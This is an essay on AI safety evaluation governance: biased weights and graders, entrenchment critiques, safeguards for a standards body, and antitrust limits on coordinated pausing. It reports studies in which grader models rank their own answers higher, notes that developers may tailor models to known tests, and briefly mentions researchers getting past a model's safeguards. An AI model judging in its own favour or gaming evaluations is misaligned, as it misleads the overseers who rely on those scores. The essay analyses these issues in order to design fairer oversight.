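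Mistral's objection to the marking has merit, although a company that comes last will usually object. A developer of open models, however careful, will lose marks if an index gives credit for monitoring how people use a model, and gain them if it gives credit for letting any researcher examine the weights. No choice of criteria is neutral here, so it matters a good deal who chooses them.

A company's models may get higher marks from a grader model that the company supplies. They may also work best with its testing software, as Anthropic's models did with Anthropic's software in 2025. A supplier can change or withdraw its product halfway through a series of tests.

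A company that leads the standards body has some influence over all of these choices. It can decide which proposals the members discuss, who drafts them and which evaluators qualify. It doesn't need a majority of votes if the other members are too busy to write drafts of their own.

Finally, a company can set terms that others copy just by being first, because lawyers like to start from an existing contract. If a third developer invites evaluators in and they ask for unrestricted contact with its staff, the developer can point out that Apollo accepted less at OpenAI. Experts told Reuters that, without agreed standards or legislation, the leading companies could dictate how outsiders examine them.

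### How the weights can pick the winner

Suppose an evaluation has two parts, one on refusing misuse and one on honesty. These scores are invented:

| | Refusing misuse | Honesty | Total with 70/30 weights | Total with 30/70 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 60 | 81 | 69 |
| Company B | 70 | 85 | 74.5 | 80.5 |

If company A scores 90 on misuse and 60 on the rest of the evaluation, and company B scores 70 and 85, the weights decide which company ranks first. With 70% of the weight on misuse, A wins by 81 to 74.5. With 30%, B wins by 80.5 to 69, even though neither company's models have changed. A leads only when misuse counts for more than about 56% of the total, so with equal weights B wins narrowly, by 77.5 to 75.

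A company can get the weights it wants without arguing about them, by splitting one test into several. Suppose the members agree that every test counts equally, and A then proposes splitting misuse into hacking, biology and fraud. This looks like an improvement in coverage, but it also makes misuse three of the four tests. If the two companies score as before on each part, A now wins 82.5 to 73.75.

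The choice of pass mark can also determine which company passes. Only B passes if every company must score at least 65 on both parts, but only A passes if the requirement is at least 80 on misuse.

A biased grader can also change the outcome of a close comparison. With a 60/40 weighting in which honesty counts for 40%, A leads B by 78 to 76. If B's own model grades the honesty test and gives B's answers six extra points, B's total rises by 2.4 points to 78.4, putting B ahead.

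Anyone who has seen the scores can choose weights that produce the winner they want, so the members should publish the weights before scoring begins. Brundage and colleagues recommend a broader practice from the sciences, in which auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know any results. Publishing the honesty and misuse scores separately, along with the weight at which the ranking changes, would be even better. A hospital and a bank may have good reasons to weigh honesty and misuse differently, and separate scores would let each apply its own weights.

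### Do grader models favour their own developers?

Evaluators use grader models because people can't read thousands of long answers. Bias in these models is hard to measure, because a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early experiments for confusing accurate judgement with favouritism.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by comparing how different models ranked the same answer. The researchers took two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes Qwen. All eight, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. The answers were shown in random order, without the names of the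 models that had written them. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. The other models would also rank a good answer highly, so the comparison cancels out the answer's quality.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Even models whose answers were among the worst did this, although the size of the bias varied a lot between judges. When the models judged simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

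Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers doesn't solve the problem, since the bias appeared in the main experiment, where the names were hidden. In a smaller run with the names showing, the bias fell slightly, by 0.094 places. In other settings, names do affect judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's biases the scores in both directions. A model may also prefer its own answers because it applies the same criteria when writing and judging, which would affect a ranking in the same way as deliberate cheating.

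Stricter marking schemes don't remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studied graders that score an answer against separate criteria, and measured self-preference as a ratio, where anything above 1 means that the grader favours itself. A liking for familiar wording, which some researchers suspect is the cause, may not fully explain the bias. Among the answers that a grader found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding test, though only 1.03 on a health test. For answers that the grader recognised as its own, the ratio on the coding test was 1.88.

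The evidence that graders favour related models is weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, including four built on Qwen. Each of these four judged the other three, and nine of the 12 resulting scores were positive, meaning the judge favoured the other model. Twelve coin tosses produce nine or more heads about 7% of the time, so this result suggests a family bias but doesn't establish one. If family bias is real, Ansari and colleagues' figure is probably too low, because each model's seven "outside" judges included one from its own family.

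These experiments mostly concern medicine, coding and images, and the best evidence from a safety test conflicts with their results. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, uses three of the models it evaluates as graders. Its researchers checked whether each grader was more lenient towards its own family and found no strong pattern. The companies' relative results also stayed much the same whichever model did the grading. Graders may agree more easily on whether an answer endangers a child than on which of eight competent medical answers is best.

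We therefore can't assume that every safety score is off by a fixed amount. But an evaluator that uses a single grader should have to show that the companies rank in the same order with a different grader. Otherwise, one company could get a small advantage in many tests at once. Ansari and colleagues cite a review which found that OpenAI's models are the most popular graders in medical AI research, which could have happened without anyone planning it.

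### The charge of entrenchment

Critics of the leading companies who agree on little else make a broader accusation, that these companies promote safety rules to protect their lead.

David Sacks is its best-known advocate in the United States. The day after Amodei's September essay appeared, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post. Sacks accused the two companies of wanting to form a cartel and to have friendly evaluators police competitors that weren't at the frontier. He wrote that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies.

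A column in the same conservative outlet, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), explains how this could work. An audit costs roughly the same whatever the company's size, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. A $500,000 audit would take 10% of a firm's annual revenue if it earns $5 million, and 0.005% if it earns $10 billion. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg making the same point about social media rules in 2018, when he said that a company as large as Facebook has the resources to comply with extra rules, while a small one just getting started might struggle.

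Others focus on open models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 hundreds of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a letter supporting a permissive policy towards these models, but Anthropic did not. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* suggests that Anthropic had a commercial motive for not signing. Amodei says he doesn't want to ban open models as a category, but the magazine argues that the mandatory testing he favours could restrict them anyway.

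Chinese state media made the accusation about whole countries. The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" that would hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily compared the American companies' plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. These papers speak for a government that wants its own companies to catch up, but Amodei's essay did have a competitive element, since it also asked for tighter controls on selling chips to China. China Daily also accepted that some risks need cooperation between the two countries, which is hard to reconcile with treating the whole subject as a trick.

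The third attack, the MisAnthropic Statement, came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised it. The text, in the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), it also says the company "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Anthropic did not immediately respond to the newspaper. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter.

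The signers included both people who want AI to go faster and people who want it to slow down, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Some have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on open models. Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which grades Anthropic in its index. An institute that grades companies would look more impartial if its leaders didn't campaign against one of them.

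Sacks and the center make nearly opposite complaints in similar words. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that are too heavy for its competitors. The center alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York so that the rules would be too light for Anthropic. Both could be right, since a company benefits most from a rule that it already meets and its competitors don't.

Anthropic's defenders have several replies. Amodei answered an earlier attack from Sacks by pointing out that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups, so damaging them would make no sense (MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*). This is a fair answer for start-ups that build on Claude, but not for those that want to replace it. The essayist Alberto notes that Amodei called for safety regulation long before he had the power to shape it. Amodei has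 also listed decisions that cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that they were costly, but thinks circumstances left the company little choice in several cases. The critic Nathan Calvin lists points against the company, including its decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally and a draft federal bill that would have overridden much state law.

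A size threshold is the best reply to the complaint about small firms. According to alisav's *The Trump Administration Just Came for Anthropic, Again. Hard*, the testing law that Amodei proposed in June 2026 would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Start-ups below the threshold would pay nothing. A threshold doesn't help Meta, which can easily afford an audit but could fail one whose criteria assume that a developer can monitor its model or withdraw it after release. The criteria are therefore a more serious problem than the fees.

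Size doesn't predict a company's position very well either. Zuckerberg, who once explained how rules help large companies, advised Trump in a phone call against an industry standards body, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

A sincere person can propose a rule that happens to suit his company, so it's more useful to ask who would fail under Amodei's proposals and whether they would burden Anthropic than to argue about his sincerity. Embedded evaluators do well by this standard because they expose Anthropic's own secrets and faults, and a small competitor loses nothing when Anthropic hosts them. Chip export controls do worse, since most of the burden falls on Chinese competitors and American chipmakers. If every developer had to hire an evaluator from a short approved list, whether the requirement favoured one company would depend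 heavily on who wrote the list.

### Relying on one evaluator or one government

An evaluator can come to dominate much as a company can. METR is the obvious example, and it has earned its position by doing good work. But METR specialises in loss of control, so other dangers may get less attention if everyone relies on it. Developers will also learn what METR looks for and may fix those things first.

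A narrow focus matters more than Sacks's claim about METR's connections, because even an evaluator with no ties to any company could have one. In a review of recent work on evaluating AI agents, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue that who takes part shapes which questions evaluators ask. If most of them ask whether an agent can do a job alone, for example, they learn little about how people and agents work together. The researchers add that evaluators with different approaches can learn from disagreeing, because a disagreement may show that the question was too loosely defined.

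Depending on one government carries similar risks, as Anthropic's experience in June 2026 shows. On 10 June, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block the release of dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the essay would bring new accusations that he wanted to lock in Anthropic's dominance. On 12 June, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's newest models.

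Geomblog's *The "fable" of Anthropic and the USG* (2026) gives a tentative account of a dispute over Anthropic's model Fable. Researchers, apparently at Amazon, had found a way past the model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive apparently told the White House or the Treasury. Anthropic said the problem wasn't serious, but the White House disagreed. The government then ordered Anthropic to block access for foreigners, and the company shut the models off for everyone because it couldn't tell who was foreign.

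The complaint seems to have come from a company that makes AI models, and it reached the government through a private conversation. No independent tester settled the dispute about how serious the flaw was. The government was also already in conflict with Anthropic over military contracts, so people could reasonably wonder whether it would have treated another company the same way. The government may still have been right about the danger, and Semafor's *View* puts some of the blame on Anthropic for praising its safeguards so highly that officials were surprised when somebody got past them. It's hard to argue that Amodei had captured a regulator that acted against his company, but the procedure was still not a good one.

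A second government would help because it would have different political disputes. Britain's institute already tests American models, and a finding that both countries reached separately would be harder to dismiss as politics. More than 20 countries signed a letter in September asking the United Nations to explore an international institution to govern AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*. Such an institution would further dilute any one country's influence, but each extra government needs access to secrets, and the United States won't share classified tests with most of them. For now, the practical option is to let two or three friendly governments repeat the tests that don't depend on classified knowledge.

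### Safeguards and what they cost

No safeguard answers every kind of dominance, so a shared evaluation needs several.

| Who or what dominates | Safeguards that help most | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The author of the tests | Tests from several authors, withheld tests | Faults that no author thinks of |
| Whoever sets weights and pass marks | Weights fixed in advance, voting rules, separate scores | Real disagreement about which risks matter |
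| The supplier of the grader model | Graders from several developers, a human check | Biases that all the graders share |
| The supplier of the tools | Open software, a trial run by every developer | Dependence on free computing |
| The leader of the standards body | Outside seats, recusal, published dissent | Outsiders with ties to a company |
| The first company to set terms | Expiry dates, common minimum terms | Companies that refuse to take part |
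| A single evaluator or government | Rotation, a second opinion | Too few qualified people |

Using tests from several authors is a good start. Each developer could contribute the same number, with outsiders writing at least as many, because the developers may all prefer to avoid the same subject. Once the results exist, the organisers can recalculate them with a different author's tests left out each time, which takes almost no extra work. If company A leads only when its own tests are counted, the organisers should tell readers. The drawback of having many authors is a long and uneven set of tests, some of which measure nearly the same thing.

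Keeping tests secret stops companies from preparing for the exact questions. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on an evaluator's material without consent. They also suggest planting distinctive text in the tests, so that an evaluator can later check whether a model has learned it. But a company that writes a secret test knows what is in it, so outsiders should write all the secret tests. Because the public can't check a secret test for unfairness, the organisers should publish each one when they retire it, unless it contains something dangerous.

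Using graders from several developers reduces the effect of self-preference. If all eight of Ansari and colleagues' judges had equal votes, a model's bias towards itself would move its average rank by only about 0.15 of a place, because its own vote would be one of eight. Excluding each company's grader from its own models' results removes even that bias, but it means that different graders mark different companies' models. Suppose company A's grader marks five points lower than company B's, and a neutral third grader marks everyone. B's grader and the neutral one mark A's models, while A's grader and the neutral one mark B's. B's models then score 2.5 points lower solely because A's grader is harsher. The organisers could avoid this by taking all the graders from developers outside the comparison, or by first correcting each grader's marks against the same set of human marks.

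Human marks take time and money, but a few hundred would often be enough. They also help in deciding how to combine the graders' scores. *CAREBench* weights its three graders unequally, which agreed better with human annotators than a plain average did.

Rotating evaluators keeps any of them from becoming indispensable and makes it harder for a company to tailor its behaviour to one team, but it also loses experience. ChinaTalk lists "jury duty for AI researchers" among the topics of its podcast on pacing. Short periods of service could suit marking transcripts, but not investigating a company's whole monitoring system. For deeper work, evaluators should rotate less often, and the old and new teams should overlap.

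Voting rules matter because the companies disagree about standards. US House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that there was no consensus among them, Scripps News reports. If every member has a veto, the least careful company can block any standard stricter than it wants. Under a simple majority of companies, two of SAFA's three founders could force the third to accept a rule that suits them.

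Suppose instead that the board had nine seats (three for the founders, one for a developer of open models and five for outsiders) and needed six votes to make a decision. The founders together could neither pass a rule nor block one. The outsiders would need at least one developer to agree with them, which should protect the companies from tests that nobody can run. The board could also require seven votes to relax a safety standard. Standards would then be harder to loosen before a product launch than to tighten after an accident, but bad ones would also be hard to remove.

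For numbers such as pass marks, the board could use the middle proposal instead of the average. If five members propose tolerating failure rates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 20%, the average is 5.6% but the middle value is 2%. By exaggerating, the member who proposed 20% could raise the average a lot but would not change the middle value.

Recusal means that a company doesn't vote on its own results or on the tests it wrote. In a body with only three member companies, this would leave those decisions to the company's two main competitors, so recusal only works if enough outsiders also vote. A recused company should still be able to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues propose recording its response in the final audit, where appropriate, so that readers can see what it objected to and how the auditors answered.

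Publishing dissent is one of the easiest safeguards to adopt. If two members of a panel of seven think a test is too easy, they can say so in a page attached to the report, and readers can judge the objection for themselves when the next accident happens. The majority also can't honestly present the decision as unanimous. Some dissents will contain confidential details that the company has a right to remove, and a few will be tedious to read, but these are minor drawbacks compared with finding out years later that somebody had objected.

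Outside seats are harder to fill, because good outsiders are scarce and the companies must trust them with secrets. According to Scripps News, Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body would staff it with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Open-source representatives would have spotted a criterion that no open model can meet. But an outsider who depends on a grant from a company's investor, or hopes to work for the company, has little independence from it. Brundage and colleagues recommend a public register of such interests. They also suggest limiting the share of an audit firm's fees that comes from any one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15%, but Brundage and colleagues concede that this may be too strict when there are so few frontier developers.

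Expiry dates make it easier to change terms that spread because one company went first. If OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators lapse after the pilots, the evaluators can ask for better terms, whereas automatic renewal would require them to persuade OpenAI to reopen the agreements first. Evaluators can also set terms of their own. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter that lists control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. The letter will work only if evaluators turn down contracts that don't meet those conditions, which will be hard for a small group that needs the access.

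The founders' special rights, such as the power to choose the chair, should end on a fixed date, but each safety standard should remain in force until the members agree on a new one. If standards also expired on a fixed date, a company that disliked one could delay talks on a replacement until it ran out.

Most of these safeguards make results harder to compare. When the tests, graders and evaluators all change, nobody can tell whether a company's score fell because its models got worse or because the test got harder. Running old models on the new test helps separate the two. Suppose a company's 2026 model scored 80 on that year's test, and its successor scores 72 on a new test in 2027. If the 2026 model scores 70 on the new test, the successor has improved slightly. Developers should therefore keep old models available to evaluators for at least a year after replacing them.

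The compromise of running common tests at every company and letting a second evaluator choose its own methods would help here too. Only the common tests, which should change slowly, would be used for comparisons. The second evaluator would publish its findings without scoring them. Developers would gradually learn to do well on the common tests, and the second evaluator would try to find out whether their models had become safer or only better at those tests.

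SAFA's founders should settle its voting rules, outside seats and expiry dates before launch. Once they can choose the chair and approve the tests, changing those rules will require their votes.

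## Cooperating across companies under competition law

SAFA's three founders compete for the same customers, so competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits what they can agree on. They can share a good deal about safety, but they risk breaking the law if they agree on what to build or when to release it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the American government to relax this limit. Within a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic and three competitors, alleging that they had conspired to slow AI down.

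### Two standards in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that decides on its own to delay a model doesn't violate Section 1, because it hasn't made an agreement with anyone.

Courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. They condemn a few kinds outright (*per se*), without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output usually fall into this group. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes an exception that could matter for AI. Courts sometimes judge even an output restriction by its effects if they have little experience of that kind of arrangement, or if the product couldn't exist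 without some cooperation, as in a sports league.

Safety may not count as a benefit to competition. An American engineers' association banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", as Felstead recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). The main difference with AI is the scale of the possible harm. AI companies could also argue that a catastrophe would hurt people who never bought their product, but a bridge collapse also kills people who never hired the engineer.

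The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the act, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue too. Private plaintiffs who win get three times their losses. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise against an agreement that would probably survive in court.

### From sharing a test to delaying a release

The legal risk depends mostly on how far the cooperation goes. No court appears to have ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers, so the middle column of this table is a prediction based largely on Felstead's analysis.

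| What competitors do together | Likely treatment | What would add risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share test methods | Rule of reason, low risk | Tests designed to make a competitor fail |
| Share findings on a released model | Rule of reason, low risk | Discussion of prices or future versions |
| Share findings on an unreleased model | Rule of reason, moderate risk | Details that reveal its abilities or launch date |
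| Agree a common safety threshold | Rule of reason if each company decides what to do about a failure | A joint promise to withhold models that fail, or a threshold that shuts out competitors |
| Agree to delay a release | Possibly condemned outright | Almost any joint commitment on timing |

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models in 2025 without an exemption from competition law. Felstead thinks cross-testing, sharing incident reports and building models together for safety research are unlikely to raise serious concerns.

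The risk rises when companies share findings on an unreleased model, because the tester learns what a competitor will sell and perhaps when. If OpenAI tested Anthropic's next model and found that it wrote code less well than OpenAI's current one, OpenAI could postpone its own next release or keep its prices up, knowing that it faced no threat for a few months. Customers would lose out even though the companies had agreed only to the test.

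The legal risk rises much further when companies move from sharing facts to making promises. If companies learn that a model gave usable advice on nerve agents in 3% of attempts, each can act on that fact as it likes, but an agreement that none of them will release a model that scores above 1% is a joint decision about what customers can buy. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly distinguishes agreeing to slow down together from investing jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Careful wording won't help much if the companies coordinate their timetables anyway.

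### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) is the most detailed plan for a joint delay. It proposes that evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and holds back related research. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models. The developer then studies the problem, with help from the evaluators, and puts safeguards in place. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the one it failed.

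The proposal comes in four versions. The descriptions and weaknesses are from Alaga and Schuett, and the legal assessments are from Felstead.

| Version | How a pause comes about | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Companies publish test results, and the public presses them to stop | Low, because there is no agreement | Companies can ignore the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract with one another, with penalties for breaking it | High, and possibly illegal outright | A company can pay the penalty and carry on |
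| Mutual auditor | Each company signs with the same auditor, and a failure at one company stops similar work at all of them | Between the two above | One auditor has a great deal of power |
| Legal requirement | A regulator enforces the pause | None for companies that obey the law | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

Alaga and Schuett would eventually like a legal requirement, but they find the mutual auditor particularly promising because it is useful and realistic. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could act as the auditor, METR's predecessor. They imagined that having each company contract separately with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, though they stressed that they weren't antitrust experts.

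Felstead is more doubtful, because one company's failure would still stop another company's work. Courts can also treat separate contracts with a common partner as one agreement between competitors if each company signs because it expects the others to. An independent auditor with objective tests would at least let the companies argue for the rule of reason. Felstead's view is more convincing, because customers lose the same products whether the pause is announced by the companies or by their auditor.

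The terms that make a pause work also make it easier to challenge in court. Companies won't pause unless they know their competitors have paused too, so they need commitments, notices, checks and penalties. Felstead points out that a plaintiff could use each of these to prove that an agreement exists.

A pause could also help some competitors at the expense of others. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger one to hold competitors back, and that a lagging company might do the same to catch up. They suggest transparent tests and whistleblower protection. They also want participants not to release the weights of frontier models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. That makes sense for safety, but it would shut out companies whose business depends on open models, and those companies might well sue.

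### Felstead's remedies

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues in a 2025 paper that fear of antitrust law can deter safety work that is probably legal. The paper sets out several ways to reduce that fear.

Congress could broaden the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The act already requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and testing under a contract. Companies that notify the government of a joint venture can also limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $100 million instead of $300 million in the earlier example. Peer testing probably qualifies, but a joint pause probably doesn't, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product. Felstead suggests amending it to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, as long as they are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

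The act also protects standards bodies, which could help SAFA. But it covers only bodies with open and balanced procedures, so one run by three companies for their own benefit would struggle to qualify. The protection also doesn't extend to a body's members.

Another option is to copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information or assistance that helps to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk". Felstead sees considerable merit in it. But a company could argue that delaying its model counts as "assistance", so Congress would need to state whether the exemption covers delays.

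The government could also act without Congress. From 2000 to 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors. These included safe harbours for groups with no more than 20% of a market and for joint research that had at least three independent rivals. Neither would help the few companies at the frontier much, so Felstead proposes new guidelines with a safe harbour specifically for AI safety.

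Finally, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may answer that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Felstead suspects that the possibility of the third answer deters companies from asking, because it would leave them more worried than before. A favourable letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and the department could later change its mind.

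Two of these remedies are already available for peer testing. Anthropic and OpenAI could sign a contract like the one they discussed in 2026, notify the government under the 1993 act, and ask for a business review letter. This would be much quicker than waiting for a new law, and they would probably win any lawsuits they still faced.

Felstead (2026) argues that the cleanest solution for pauses is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead concedes that this is the least likely remedy in the near term, and warns against giving AI companies a general exemption.

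### The open letter and the request for waivers

The question became urgent in late July 2026, when employees of frontier companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They don't call for an immediate slowdown or mention antitrust law, but they do identify the underlying problem that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone.

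Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Dario Amodei signed it. By one rough count, 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed within about a day, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The signers disagreed about what should happen next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

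In an essay six weeks later, Amodei listed coordination between companies as the second of his three steps and suggested that the government could help by mediating or issuing waivers. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), these would let American companies set safety standards together without breaking antitrust law. Sam Altman said two days later that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

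The request seems to have broadened after that. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, but by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

*Buist v. Anthropic* was filed in a federal court in California on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. It seeks triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also argue that the companies' request for a waiver shows they knew the legal risk. They don't claim that the safety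 concerns are fake.

The evidence for an agreement looks thin. The other executives welcomed Amodei's essay, but none named a model his company would delay. Lehane's remark is more awkward because it shows that three of the companies were talking in private, but it doesn't show what they agreed. Even a weak case could discourage companies from discussing their plans in public, which would make honest cooperation harder to distinguish from collusion.

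### What the authorities have said

American officials have offered to talk but have been unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" but had to keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging".

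Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the antitrust division, was more encouraging. He said the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he also offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said none had asked for a meeting. Companies that were publicly asking for a waiver could have contacted the division directly.

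The 2014 cybersecurity guidance would be a good model for warnings about jailbreaks, stolen weights or agents that escape a test. It covers technical information about threats, so it would do little to support an agreement on the pace of development. Mondaq also reports that Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, sees no need for an exemption because the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety.

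Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) agreed in November that no exemption was needed. Several still wanted guidance or a business review letter. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In February the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing their old guidelines, and they were still working on the new ones in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

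The Justice Department's memo of 3 December on corporate use of AI doesn't seem to fill the gap. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as guidance on how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls.

The White House's encouragement doesn't protect the companies either, even though officials told SAFA's founders to agree among themselves. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil*, a 1940 price-fixing case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity.

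### The European Union

European law starts from a similar rule. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) cites a senior European Commission official as saying that an exchange of information can be enough. The official was talking about pricing software, but the same reasoning could apply to two developers that swap launch plans while testing each other's models.

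The EU is more explicit than the United States about when cooperation is acceptable. Article 101 allows agreements that bring technical progress, if consumers share the benefit and the restrictions are no greater than necessary. A separate regulation automatically exempts some joint research, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and it excludes agreements to limit output. Frontier developers would therefore usually have to justify a joint project case by case. European and British competition authorities appear to have said nothing specific about safety cooperation between AI developers. An American waiver wouldn't protect these companies in Europe, where they also sell.

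### Designs that lower the risk

An independent intermediary can keep commercial information away from competitors. If METR tested an unreleased Google model and found an attack that probably works on other models, it could give the other developers the attack and a suggested fix without naming Google or describing the model. Each company would then decide for itself what to do.

Companies that share information through an intermediary can still breach competition law if the intermediary passes on too much. Mayer Brown reports that Britain's competition authority is investigating hotel chains suspected of sharing information through a common data provider. American appeal courts have asked whether a shared pricing tool pools competitors' private data. An evaluator that told OpenAI when Anthropic planned to launch its next model would create the same problem.

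Companies that test each other's models directly can each set up an internal information barrier. The staff who test a competitor's model would have no say over prices, products or launches, and a lawyer would check their reports before anyone else read them. This is hard to arrange because the best testers often help develop their own company's models. A company might have to keep them off related work for a few months.

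Delaying or combining results also helps, but combining them requires enough participants. If two companies publish only their average failure rate of 14%, the one that failed 10% of tests knows that the other failed 18%. With five companies, each can work out only the average of the other four. Companies can't wait three months to hear that a common safeguard has stopped working, so they should share urgent technical warnings at once and hold back the comparative scores, which are more useful for sales than for safety work.

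The discussions should exclude prices, customers, training budgets and release dates. Release dates are the hardest to exclude, because an invitation to test an unreleased model suggests that a launch is near. The intermediary could make launch dates harder to infer by testing models at regular intervals throughout development.

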